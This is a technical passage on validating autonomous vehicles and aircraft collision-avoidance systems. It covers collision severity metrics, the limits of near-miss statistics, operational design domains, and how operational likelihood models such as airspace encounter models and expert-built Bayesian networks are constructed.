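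Calling a crash "unavoidable" because its DRAC exceeds the limit can excuse a planner that braked too late, since DRAC rises while a vehicle waits to brake. The truck in the earlier example could have stopped in time by decelerating at 4.2 m/s². After 0.6 seconds without braking, it would be 6 metres from the car and need 8.3 m/s², which is beyond the limit. Before clearing the planner of blame, an engineer would have to check whether earlier braking could have prevented the crash.

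### Counting severity as well as frequency

Warner and colleagues scored the severity of each collision as the square of the relative speed at impact, which is proportional to the energy involved. Testers can assign a loss of this kind to every run, with zero for a safe run, and summarise the losses in several ways. *Expected loss* is the average over all runs. *Value at risk* at the 99.5% level is the smallest loss that at least 99.5% of runs do not exceed. *Conditional value at risk* at that level is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of runs.

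Suppose two trucks each collide in 10 of every 1,000 runs. Truck A always hits at 10 metres per second. Truck B hits at 6 metres per second nine times and at 26 metres per second once.

| | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | 100 | 36 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99.5% | 100 | 164 |

Both trucks have the same failure probability and expected loss. Truck B has the lower value at risk because that metric is unaffected by the size of the losses beyond it. Conditional value at risk includes those losses, so for truck B it is the average of the five worst runs (one loss of 676 and four of 36), which is 164.

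The choice of level matters too. *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter on testing automated decision-making, mentions the fifth percentile and the average below it as possible summaries. For these trucks, the worst 5% of runs include 40 safe ones for every 10 collisions, and the average loss over those runs is 20 for both trucks. A level suited to everyday losses can hide the difference between two rare ones, while a level strict enough to reveal it depends on very few runs. A tester who simulated truck B 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing the severe collision, and in that case would probably conclude that B was the safer truck.

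Measuring harm instead of counting collisions can change the apparent size of a safety benefit. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated Waymo's driving software in reconstructed fatal collisions. The software prevented 12 of 16 collisions, or 75%, and removed 93% of the serious injury risk. A reference model of a human driver prevented 10 of the 16 and removed 84% of the risk. An injury measure also accounts for a pedestrian's greater vulnerability than a driver's at the same impact speed, which squared speed does not.

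### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they would be a convenient substitute if they predicted crashes reliably. Traffic researchers often picture the relationship as a "safety pyramid", with crashes at the narrow top and lesser events at the broad base. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) uses this pyramid to introduce the study of near misses. However, converting a count of near misses into a crash rate requires a known, constant ratio between the layers.

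There is good evidence that near misses identify dangerous places. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard-braking records from Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after the team allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking corresponds to 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Such data can help rank roads within a state, but no one could use it to estimate crashes from braking events in a third state.

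The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network* (2025), a report on sudden braking and acceleration, cites an earlier finding of about 147 hard-braking events per crash in roadworks. It warns, however, that the acceleration thresholds have since changed.

Some researchers use *extreme value theory* to avoid assuming a fixed ratio. They fit a curve to the lowest times to collision and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applies this method to five junctions in Leeds. The researchers simulated each junction for five hours, once with drivers that followed fixed rules and once with a model trained on real traffic, and compared the predictions with police records. Predictions based on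 the trained model's near misses fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions. The rule-based drivers, which the researchers had not calibrated to the junctions, gave no useful predictions.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The five junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the intervals were wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The method was also unstable. At one junction that had one crash a year, averaging separate fits to each simulated hour predicted 1.79, while a single fit to the combined data predicted 0.01. The combined fit began at a TTC of 1.4 seconds, and its curve ended 1.43 seconds further on, just past the point of collision. A slight change in the curve's shape would have ended it before that point and made the prediction zero.

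The collisions in the Leeds simulations were an even worse guide to real crash rates. At one junction the trained model produced 27 in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, where police recorded fewer than three a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. Testers of autonomous vehicles who use similar traffic models should therefore be wary of treating simulated collisions as more realistic than simulated near misses.

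Predicting whether a particular encounter will end in a crash is a different task from predicting a crash rate. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used several danger scores to trigger warnings in recordings of real driving. At thresholds that caught at least 90% of dangerous events, 65% of the warnings from two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) were correct. That is poor, because 180 of the 309 recordings were dangerous, so warning every time would have been right 58% of the time. At thresholds that caught 80%, 99% of TTC's warnings were correct, so TTC could identify most dangerous events reliably but caught more only by giving many false warnings. With a score based on the braking needed to avoid a crash, 97% of warnings were correct at the 90% level, but this fell to 70% on a second collection of recordings.

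*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute risk, since many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Ratios of near misses to crashes taken from human traffic are especially doubtful for automated vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) finds that automated and human drivers have different mixes of crash types, even under several definitions of a reportable crash. A given type of near miss may therefore precede a crash more often for one kind of driver than for the other. Near misses are still useful for guiding a search for failures, where the tester only needs to know which run came closer to failure.

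### When the property omits a harm

A system can satisfy its formula and still cause harm that the formula doesn't cover. For example, a car parked in a motorway lane satisfies "never drive into anything". Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that when the Waymo was at fault, the mistake was almost always excessive caution. In one case, the Waymo had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A formula that covered only what the Waymo drove into would have missed that mistake.

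"Never crash" has the opposite problem, because no car can avoid every vehicle that swerves into it. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America suggest "never crash, unless …" and note that someone then has to specify the exceptions. An obvious exception is crashes that were someone else's fault. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, objects that rules for sharing blame vary widely between US states, so crash counts would be inconsistent. Excluding those crashes would also remove an incentive to drive defensively. Testers can instead count every collision in the failure probability and use a narrower property to decide which faults to fix first.

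Other harms involve no collision. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) lists interference with emergency services and traffic violations alongside crashes. Engineers can write a formula for each, such as "whenever a fire engine is within 50 metres, the car eventually clears its path within 10 seconds". Joining all the formulas with "and" would give one verdict, but its robustness would compare metres of separation with seconds of delay, which brings back the units problem. Scoring each property separately is more informative. *Policy Validation* does this for aircraft by plotting the probability of collision against the number of times the system changes its instructions, so that engineers can see how much extra disruption to the pilot comes with a gain in safety.

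## What is an operational likelihood model?

An *operational likelihood model* is a probability distribution, p(x), that gives how often each condition or disturbance x occurs in operation. It is also called the nominal distribution or the disturbance model. The failure probability is the total of p(x) over the conditions that cause a failure. The system determines which conditions those are, but p(x) depends on where and when people use the system, so the failure probability depends on both the system and its operating conditions.

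The same is true of any average test score. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, and both would have measured 90.7% if they had weighted their results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

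### The drone under different operating models

The delivery drone described earlier fails in fog whenever the wind is moderate or strong. Such wind occurs on 40% of flights and fog on 10%, so the drone's failure probability is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. In the table below, only the operating model changes.

| Operating model | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Original wind and fog | 0.04 |
| Fog on 30% of flights | 0.12 |
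| All six kinds of weather equally likely | 0.33 |
| No flights in strong wind | 0.033 |
| Original frequencies, unknown link between wind and fog | 0 to 0.10 |

On the foggier route, the drone fails three times as often because it meets fog three times as often.

The figure is 0.33 because two of the six kinds of weather cause a failure. Testers can adopt this model without noticing, by trying each kind of weather once and reporting that a third of the tests failed. This gives strong wind with fog the same weight as calm, clear air, which is 54 times as common. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combinatorial testing, which selects tests to cover combinations of conditions efficiently. The test results are still useful, because anyone who knows the real frequencies can reweight them and get 0.04.

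In the last row, wind and fog are no longer assumed to be independent. If fog formed only in calm air, the drone would never fail. If fog formed only in moderate or strong wind, every foggy flight would fail, and the failure probability would be 0.10. So p(x) has to give the frequency of each combination of wind and fog, not just their separate frequencies.

### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

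A driving automation system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes this definition from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. The conditions can include limits on weather, location and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

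ISO's specification for ODDs (2023) also defines a *target operational domain*, meaning the real conditions in which a vehicle will have to drive, including any outside the ODD. Both domains are sets of conditions, and neither definition covers how often each condition occurs. ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025), a machine-readable format for ODDs, likewise builds a domain from rules that include or exclude conditions.

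A set is enough to decide whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD, but not to calculate a failure probability. In the drone table, every model except the ban on strong wind permits the same six kinds of weather, yet their failure probabilities range from 0 to one third. ISO treats the ODD of a fully automated car, which can drive everywhere, as unlimited. Such a car would have the same ODD in a desert as in a snowy city, but its failure probability would likely differ.

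Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that a target domain therefore has to be a distribution. They consider a self-driving car in one city in winter and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but rain, darkness and traffic change. In their numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of all scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. If the car failed in one of every 1,000 adverse scenarios and never in any other, its failure probability would be 0.00014 in winter and 0.00009 in summer. The smaller share of adverse scenarios is evidence that summer is safer but doesn't prove it, because a car that had trouble only with cyclists might do worse in summer.

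This uncertainty reduces the value of old evidence. In the same example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under the deliberately cautious method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* proposes calculating the risk of an ODD as the sum of the risks of its component scenarios. Calculating each scenario's risk requires knowing how often the scenario occurs and how the vehicle performs in it.

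### The operational profile in software engineering

In software engineering, *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's *operational profile* as its inputs and their relative frequencies. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) calls the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and describes a systematic way to determine it. Slides by Musa (1999) show part of a telephone service's profile, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%.

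Like autonomous systems, most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and changing a single bit can turn a success into a failure. Musa and Ackerman therefore select tests at random, in the proportions given by the profile, instead of trying to cover the inputs. The failure rate at the end of testing should then match the rate in the field, as long as the software and its use stay the same.

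Testers often save time by leaving out repetitive runs, which makes failures more frequent in testing than in use. Musa and Ackerman correct for this with a compression factor. In their example the factor is 2, so they expect the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in testing.

An operational profile is an operational likelihood model for software. For a vehicle, x must also include the weather, sensor errors and the behaviour of other road users, who may react to what the vehicle does.

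### What the distribution can cover

In some tests, x describes only the *starting conditions*. Moss and colleagues tested a simulated agent that moves along a line and has to stop within one unit of the origin. It can sense its position accurately only near a light at position 10. Their p(x) covers only the agent's starting position, which follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. Because the agent's observations contain random errors, it can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same start. The calculation then needs r(x), the probability of failure given x:

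P_fail = sum of p(x) × r(x)

Calculating the drone's failure probability would require this formula if unrecorded gusts affected the outcome. If the drone failed on half its flights in moderate wind with fog and on all its flights in strong wind with fog, its failure probability would be 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.025. The gusts are still part of the operating conditions even though x omits them. Their frequencies are now built into the simulator, where an assessor may not think to check them.

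In other tests, x consists of *scene parameters*, which stay fixed throughout a run. The wind and fog in the drone's tests are scene parameters. The approach angle and distance in the runway detector's tests are too, because each test is a single image.

When x includes disturbances at each time step, their probabilities can depend on the current state s. Corso and colleagues write this dependence as p(x | s). The likelihood of a whole run is the likelihood of its starting state multiplied by the likelihood of each step.

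Suppose gusts blow during 10% of all seconds. If each second were independent, the probability of three gusty seconds in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a gusty second is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, which is 81 times as high. A drone that can handle one gusty second but not three in a row would look far safer under a model that assumes independence. To model the dependence, the simulator has to include in its state whether the previous second was gusty. Software testers have used similar models. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a *usage model*, which lists a system's states of use, the permitted moves between them and the probability of each move.

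State-dependent probabilities also let engineers model how other people react to the system under test. Suppose that in each second, another driver cuts in front of a self-driving car with probability 0.01 if the car leaves a long gap and 0.001 if it leaves a short one. A car that always leaves long gaps will have ten times as many cut-ins on average as one that always leaves short gaps, even if engineers test both with the same p(x | s). If the engineers gave both cars the same fixed schedule of cut-ins, they would miss this effect.

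### Conditioning on part of the domain

Many systems operate only some of the time, so testers restrict p(x) to the relevant conditions and divide by the total probability of those conditions. They get the failure distribution the same way, by restricting p(x) to failures.

For the drone, a ban on flying in strong wind removes failures with a total probability of 0.01 and leaves 0.03. Only 90% of the original flights remain, so the failure probability per flight is 0.03 / 0.9, or about 0.033. The undivided figure, 0.03, is the failure probability per planned delivery, including cancelled deliveries in the total.

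A conditional probability applies only while the condition holds. If the drone's operator relies on forecasts that miss strong wind one time in five, some flights will still take off in strong wind, and the failure probability per flight will be 0.032 / 0.92, or about 0.035. ISO asks that vehicles be able to carry out a fallback manoeuvre when they leave their ODD, and that they be tested in scenarios outside it.

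Moss and colleagues condition on the aircraft being on approach, because their runway detector is active only during landing. Their estimate of 0.0058 is therefore the probability that the detector misses the runway in an image taken on approach.

Conditioning can also reveal a problem that an average hides. Wiesbrock gives the example of an automated train that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. Its detector misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, which is 200 times as often. If the two groups are equally common, the average is still roughly the permitted one in 100 million. Wiesbrock argues that the limit should apply to each group separately. A tester would then calculate one failure probability for each group, using the distribution of weather, lighting and other conditions given that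 group.

### Units of exposure

Every failure probability has a *unit of exposure*, such as an image, an encounter or a flight. The drone's is a flight, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a traffic scenario. To predict how many failures will occur in a year, an operator usually needs a rate per hour or per mile. The conversion requires the frequency of encounters:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

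Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in 0.2% of encounters, and an aircraft has one encounter every 500 flight hours. The system then fails 0.002 / 500 = 0.000004 times per flight hour, or once every 250,000 hours. In airspace with ten times as many encounters of the same kind, the same system would fail once every 25,000 hours.

The probability per encounter also depends on how engineers define an encounter. If they widen the definition to include aircraft that pass at a safe distance, they might record five times as many encounters and the same number of failures. The failure probability per encounter would drop from 0.002 to 0.0004, but the rate would still be one failure every 250,000 hours. Two systems can therefore be compared fairly by failure probability per encounter only if the same definition is used for both.

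A rate can be turned back into a probability for a longer period. If failures occur independently at a steady rate λ, the probability of no failure during a time t is

R = e^(−λt)

For the aircraft, the probability of 10,000 hours without a failure is e^(−0.04), or about 96%. Musa and Ackerman use this formula for software. In one of their examples, a program has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without a failure, which corresponds to at most about five failures per million hours. They count processor time because software cannot fail when it isn't running. But a faster processor does more work in an hour, so the failure rate depends on the machine.

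These conversions can be very inaccurate if failures cluster. Suppose a camera system misses the runway in one image in 1,000 and takes 200 images on each approach. If the misses are independent, 18% of approaches contain at least one. If poor visibility instead causes the system to miss the runway in every image on a few approaches and in none on the others, the probability per image is the same, but only 0.1% of approaches are affected. The second pattern is probably more dangerous, because the system never finds the runway on those approaches.

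### Typical, worst-case or agreed conditions

Authors differ on what p(x) should represent. Wiesbrock wants test cases in proportion to their real frequencies, since a customer who is promised 99.9% accuracy expects it where the system will operate. A model of typical operation lets an operator forecast failures. For the drone, it predicts about 40 in every 1,000 flights. But an average over many routes may be a poor guide to any one of them. A customer on the foggy route would see about 120 failures in every 1,000 flights.

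A tester who doesn't know where the drone will fly could use the worst credible environment instead. If no route has fog on more than 30% of flights, and the wind is always as in the table and independent of fog, the tester can claim that the failure probability is at most 0.12 on every route. However, a tester who relies on this limit may reject a drone that would be acceptable on most routes.

It is also hard to decide what is credible. With no limit on the environment, the worst one is strong wind and fog on every flight, where the failure probability is 1. Any system with even one failing condition would get the same result, so the figure would show only that a failure exists, which falsification already shows. The worst environment also differs between systems. The foggy route is hard for this drone but would be easy for one that failed only when sunlight dazzled its camera.

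The third option is to make p(x) part of the requirements. Wiesbrock proposes that customers use it to specify the environment they have in mind and the accuracy they expect there. In Musa and Ackerman's acceptance tests, the buyer and the supplier agree on the operational profile before testing the software. ISO similarly suggests treating the target domain as a requirement for every vehicle that will operate in it, although its target domain contains no frequencies. An agreed model prevents disputes like the one between the two testers of the cat and dog classifier, and lets a buyer compare products fairly. It supports the claim that a product meets the contract, but the real frequencies may differ. If a city agreed to a model with fog on 10% of flights but had fog on 30%, the drone could comply with the contract and still fail three times as often as the city expected.

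Real frequencies matter most to the people exposed to the risk, because the number of accidents depends on those frequencies. Testers can make it easier to switch between models by reporting a failure rate for each condition as well as an overall rate. An operator could then apply the frequencies for a particular route without repeating the tests. This works only if the conditions are narrow enough. If the drone fails in thick fog but not in thin fog, a single failure rate for "fog" will be wrong on any route with a different mix of the two than the tests had. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that testers can hardly ever do this systematically with realistic resources.

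## How are operational likelihood models built?

Engineers can learn p(x) from recordings if they have enough of them. Radar tracks aircraft across most of the United States, and instrumented cars and roadside cameras record large amounts of ordinary traffic. Where recordings are scarce, engineers can assemble the distribution from published statistics and expert judgement, or derive it from a requirement that part of the system must meet.

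### Turning radar tracks into encounters

An *airspace encounter model* is a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft come close to each other. Engineers draw millions of encounters from it and simulate each one with and without a collision-avoidance system to count how many near mid-air collisions the system prevents and how many it causes.

Early models of aircraft encounters used little data. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built the first in 1984 from 1,683 encounters recorded at 12 radar sites, and it covered only vertical motion. Another used 2,387 encounters from six sites. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) compares these with a new model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, which used 427,367 encounters from 134 sites. Earlier models allowed an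 aircraft at most one manoeuvre in each dimension, but the new radar tracks showed that aircraft often make several during an encounter.

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) explains how the laboratory built the model, and gives slightly lower totals of 411,867 encounters and more than 120 radars. The radars reported each aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds for nine months. Software joined the reports into tracks, discarded impossible jumps, smoothed out noise and estimated a position for every second.

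The software then looked for pairs of aircraft at risk of colliding, using a test adapted from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Between about 4,500 and 9,500 feet, a pair counted as an encounter if it met two conditions at the same moment:

- The aircraft were within 0.55 nautical miles of each other horizontally, or would be within 25 seconds.
- They were within 750 feet of each other vertically, or would reach the same altitude within 25 seconds.

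A coarse search found 5,156,995 candidate pairs of aircraft, and stricter tests reduced them to 943,386. The team then removed 343,592 pairs in which neither aircraft was using air traffic control, 125,003 formation flights, 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways. That left 411,867 pairs.

Because of these exclusions, encounters drawn from this model would not reveal that a collision-avoidance system raised a false alarm on every parallel approach. To check whether the search was missing real dangers, the team compared its results with 23 actual TCAS alerts for which it had both aircraft's positions. The search had found 20 of them.

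### Fitting and sampling the network

The model uses 16 variables to describe an encounter, including the altitude layer, the class of airspace, each aircraft's speed, turn rate and vertical rate, and the angle and distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The team divided each continuous variable into bins, such as nine ranges of vertical rate. The variables still have about 450 billion possible combinations, roughly a million for every recorded encounter, which is too many to estimate a separate probability for each combination.

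A *Bayesian network* reduces the number of probabilities needed by recording which variables depend directly on which others. In its diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend directly on the value of the first. Each variable then needs a table covering only itself and the variables with arrows into it.

For example, airspace class depends only on altitude layer. In the lowest layer, the team counted 22,504 encounters in class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, and 175,456 in the other classes. The model adds one to each of the four class counts so that no class has a probability of zero. The probability of class B is therefore 22,505 / 197,964, or about 0.114.

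Designers of earlier models mostly chose the dependencies by engineering judgement. Lincoln Laboratory used a search program that scored candidate networks by how well the radar data supported them. An extra dependency improves the score only if there is enough data to justify the additional probabilities. In a related model of single aircraft, a network with no dependencies needed 16 probabilities, a fully connected one needed 7,651,840, and the best-scoring one needed 9,296.

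A second network describes how the aircraft's motion changes from one second to the next. At low altitude, an aircraft in level flight (climbing or descending at less than 400 feet per minute) is still level a second later with probability 0.9966. The chance that it stays level for 40 seconds is 0.9966^40, or about 87%.

This second network is a *Markov model*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The model needs much less data because of this assumption, but it also treats a turn that began 30 seconds ago as no more likely to end in the next second than an otherwise identical turn that has just begun. Real pilots usually turn towards a chosen heading and stop turning when they reach it.

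To generate an encounter, a program works through these steps:

1. It draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class given that layer, and so on along the arrows until every variable has a bin.
2. It picks a value at random within each bin, or zero if the bin includes zero.
3. It draws 50 seconds of turns, climbs and descents for the two aircraft from the second network.
4. It simulates each aircraft's flight separately, then shifts and rotates the two paths so that the aircraft are at the chosen angle and distance after 40 seconds.

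The last step ensures that the aircraft meet as intended if nothing intervenes. Engineers can then add a collision-avoidance system and see whether it changes the outcome.

### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

The 411,867 encounters belong to a *correlated* model, in which both aircraft carry transponders, which report identity and altitude to radar, and at least one is using air traffic control. A controller may already have told one aircraft to turn because of the other, so their movements are related. The model can learn this relationship only from recorded pairs.

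An *uncorrelated* model covers aircraft that come close by accident, with no controller involved. Engineers can then model one aircraft at a time and combine the flights at random, so they don't need recorded encounters. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) describes such a model, with seven variables, built from four weeks of radar data that contained more than 295,000 flight hours.

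Some of the aircraft this model must represent carry no transponder, so radar usually cannot measure their altitude. Weinert and colleagues used small aircraft with transponders as substitutes. An earlier comparison had supported this for conventional aircraft but not for balloons, gliders or ultralights, which need their own models.

There are hardly any records of other kinds of aircraft. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a model of air-ambulance helicopters based on 758 flight hours, and a model that generates routes for commercial drones from maps of the infrastructure they might inspect. It marks encounters between these drones and aircraft under air traffic control as unknown or still in development.

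### Where the radar data run out

Even the large correlated model has little data on some conditions. At low altitude, the team recorded 7.7 million seconds of level flight but only 6,306 seconds of descent at more than 3,000 feet per minute. No aircraft went from either state to climbing at more than 3,000 feet per minute within one second. Adding one to every count gives this switch a probability of 1 in 7.7 million from level flight and 1 in 6,315 from a fast descent. The second probability is about 1,200 times as high only because there are fewer observations of fast descents. The simulator treats the new climb rate as a target that the aircraft takes time to reach, which reduces the effect of this error, but the frequency of such attempts still comes from the add-one rule rather than from radar data.

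Data cleaning can also remove real but rare events. Weinert and colleagues discarded speeds above 600 knots and vertical rates above 5,000 feet per minute. They acknowledge that some of the high speeds may have come from aircraft breaking the rules. Removing them makes the data more representative of typical flight but less representative of unusual flight, where failures may be concentrated.

Recorded encounters are also an imperfect basis for testing collision avoidance, because the model is supposed to describe how aircraft fly without such a system and some of the recorded pilots were probably following TCAS instructions. The radar data don't show which ones were. If pilots had obeyed every instruction, the most dangerous encounters would have been missing from the data. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected little bias because US pilots had a fairly low response rate to the instructions.

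### Checking a fitted model

Researchers can check a model by comparing recorded and generated encounters on a property that the model does not include as a variable. The correlated model has no variable for whether the aircraft cross in altitude, although TCAS treats such encounters differently. Kochenderfer and colleagues found crossings in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and in 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already close 40 seconds beforehand and approaching each other slowly made up 0.34% of the recorded set and 0.56% of the generated set.

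The team took these results as evidence that the model was realistic. The agreement on crossings is good enough for many purposes, but slow-closing encounters were 65% too common. The generated set contained 56 of them, compared with the 34 expected from the recorded rate, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. TCAS is less effective in slow-closing encounters. If it failed only in those, the failure probability estimated with the model would be 65% too high.

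Both checks also compared the model with the data used to build it. A stricter test uses *held-out data*, meaning recordings that played no part in the fitting. Engineers could fit the model to eight months of radar data, then compute its average log-likelihood over the encounters in the ninth. A model that has merely fitted chance patterns in the first eight months will score well on those months and badly on the ninth. Holding out a whole month or region is better than holding out randomly selected seconds, because neighbouring seconds of one flight are nearly identical.

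This score can detect errors that a comparison of averages would miss. In the earlier example, gusts blow 10% of the time but usually last several seconds. A model that treats the seconds as independent has the correct overall share of gusts, but its average log-likelihood on new recordings would be about −0.33 per second, compared with −0.09 for a model that includes the dependence between successive seconds. Over 100 seconds, the better model typically gives the recording a likelihood more than a billion times as high.

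Held-out data are much less useful for checking the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a system fails only in a certain manoeuvre, and always fails in it. If the manoeuvre occurs in one encounter in 100,000 but a model gives it a probability of one in a million, the model's failure probability is ten times too low. If engineers held out a tenth of the 411,867 encounters, there would be a 66% chance that none of the held-out encounters included the manoeuvre. The faulty model would then score slightly better than a correct one, because it gives less probability to the manoeuvre and therefore more to the encounters that did occur.

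### Building a model from expert knowledge

Operators of a new automatic train may have no recordings of the situations it will meet. Wiesbrock proposes building p(x) for such systems from a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the operating domain, with their properties and the relations between them. For a railway, it includes track, signals, weather, roads that cross the line, and vehicles. The probabilistic extension adds the frequency with which each occurs.

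The first step is to divide each property into classes, such as calm, moderate and strong wind. Every combination of classes is an abstract test case, and p(x) has to give each one a probability. In the earlier cat and dog classifier example, 3/7 of the animals are dogs. If a third of dogs are black, the test case "black dog" should have a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

Next, the modeller enters a *marginal distribution* for each property, which gives the frequency of each class regardless of the other properties. These figures are often public. Weather services publish how often fog occurs in a year, and railway institutes can supply the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines. A formula can sometimes replace a list of frequencies. Wind speeds in Germany, for example, follow a known family of curves, so a program can recalculate the probability of strong wind if the modeller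 changes the definition of "strong".

Marginal distributions don't show which conditions occur together. In an ordinary Bayesian network, an expert would have to supply a table of conditional probabilities for each dependent property, and revise the tables whenever a class changed. Wiesbrock instead asks the expert for a rule, which can be logical, such as "no snow when it is warm", or a *functional dependency*, such as a curve of temperature against time of day. A program then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the marginal frequencies and follows the rule as closely as those frequencies allow. The expert can also add noise to allow for exceptions.

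The delivery drone, which fails in fog unless the air is calm, provides a small example. An expert says that fog goes with calm air and clear visibility goes with wind, but that there are exceptions. The calculation then proceeds as follows:

1. The program gives a weight of 1 to each combination that fits the rule (fog in calm air, clear air in wind) and a smaller weight, say 1/3, to each combination that doesn't.
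2. It rescales the weights so that calm air totals 0.6 and windy air 0.4, as in the weather statistics.
3. It rescales them again so that fog totals 0.1 and clear air 0.9. This disturbs the wind totals, so it repeats both steps until all the totals are right.

| | Fog | Clear air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.092 | 0.508 | 0.6 |
| Moderate or strong wind | 0.008 | 0.392 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

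Dividing by the row totals gives the conditional probability of fog, which is 15% in calm air and 2% in wind. The program enters these probabilities in a Bayesian network and does the same for every other dependent property, working from causes to effects. Testers can then sample from the completed network, as they sample aircraft encounters.

The drone's failure probability depends heavily on the amount of noise. It is 0.008 with a weight of 1/3, zero if the rule has no exceptions, and 0.04, the figure for independent wind and fog, if there is so much noise that the rule has no effect. The published weather statistics are identical in all three cases, so an expert who has no joint records of wind and fog partly chooses the answer by setting the noise level. A careful tester would report the failure probability for several noise levels.

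### When to stop dividing the conditions

A modeller can keep adding detail indefinitely. In the classifier example, dogs could be divided by colour, snout length, size and breed. Wiesbrock's rule is to stop dividing once the failure rate is uniform within each class.

Suppose a third of dogs are black, and the classifier recognises 75% of black dogs and 90% of other dogs. It then recognises 85% of dogs overall, as before. If half the dogs in the test pictures were black, a tester would measure an accuracy of 82.5% for dogs and 89.6% for all animals, even with the right proportion of dogs to cats. The customer in Wiesbrock's example was promised 90%, so the tester would wrongly reject the classifier, whose true accuracy is 90.7%. The model therefore needs separate classes for black and other dogs. If snout length made no difference to accuracy, dividing dogs by snout length would add work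 without changing the accuracy estimate.

Nobody knows the failure rates before testing, so a modeller has to guess which properties matter, test the system, and divide any class whose results are mixed.

Wiesbrock's railway model also leaves out some dependencies that clearly exist, such as cars slowing down as they approach a level crossing, and several of its distributions are uniform for simplicity. A research project has used an early version to produce test cases for a railway object detector, but a detailed trial on a specific AI system has not yet been done. Wiesbrock argues that a rough statistical model is better than none, and reports that such models gave significantly better results in experiments than tests chosen to cover combinations of conditions. This supports using the method to correct badly unbalanced tests, but is weaker support for trusting it when it produces a failure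 probability of one in a million.

### Learning traffic from recorded driving

Road users react to one another constantly and at close range, so the dependencies in traffic are too complex for an expert to write down. Researchers instead use *naturalistic driving data*, recordings of ordinary traffic. They extract the path of every road user and train a neural network to predict how each one will move next, given the road layout and everyone's recent movements. To simulate traffic, a program samples each road user's next movement from the network's predictions, updates the scene and repeats. The network serves the same purpose as the table of second-by-second transitions in an encounter model, but it can account for many more road users and details.

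This produces a usable p(x) only with some types of network. Some traffic models work like language models, with a fixed vocabulary of short movements instead of words. The network calculates a probability for each possible next movement, and multiplying the probabilities of the movements along a path gives the path's likelihood. Adaptive stress testing can use these likelihoods directly to search for the most likely failure.

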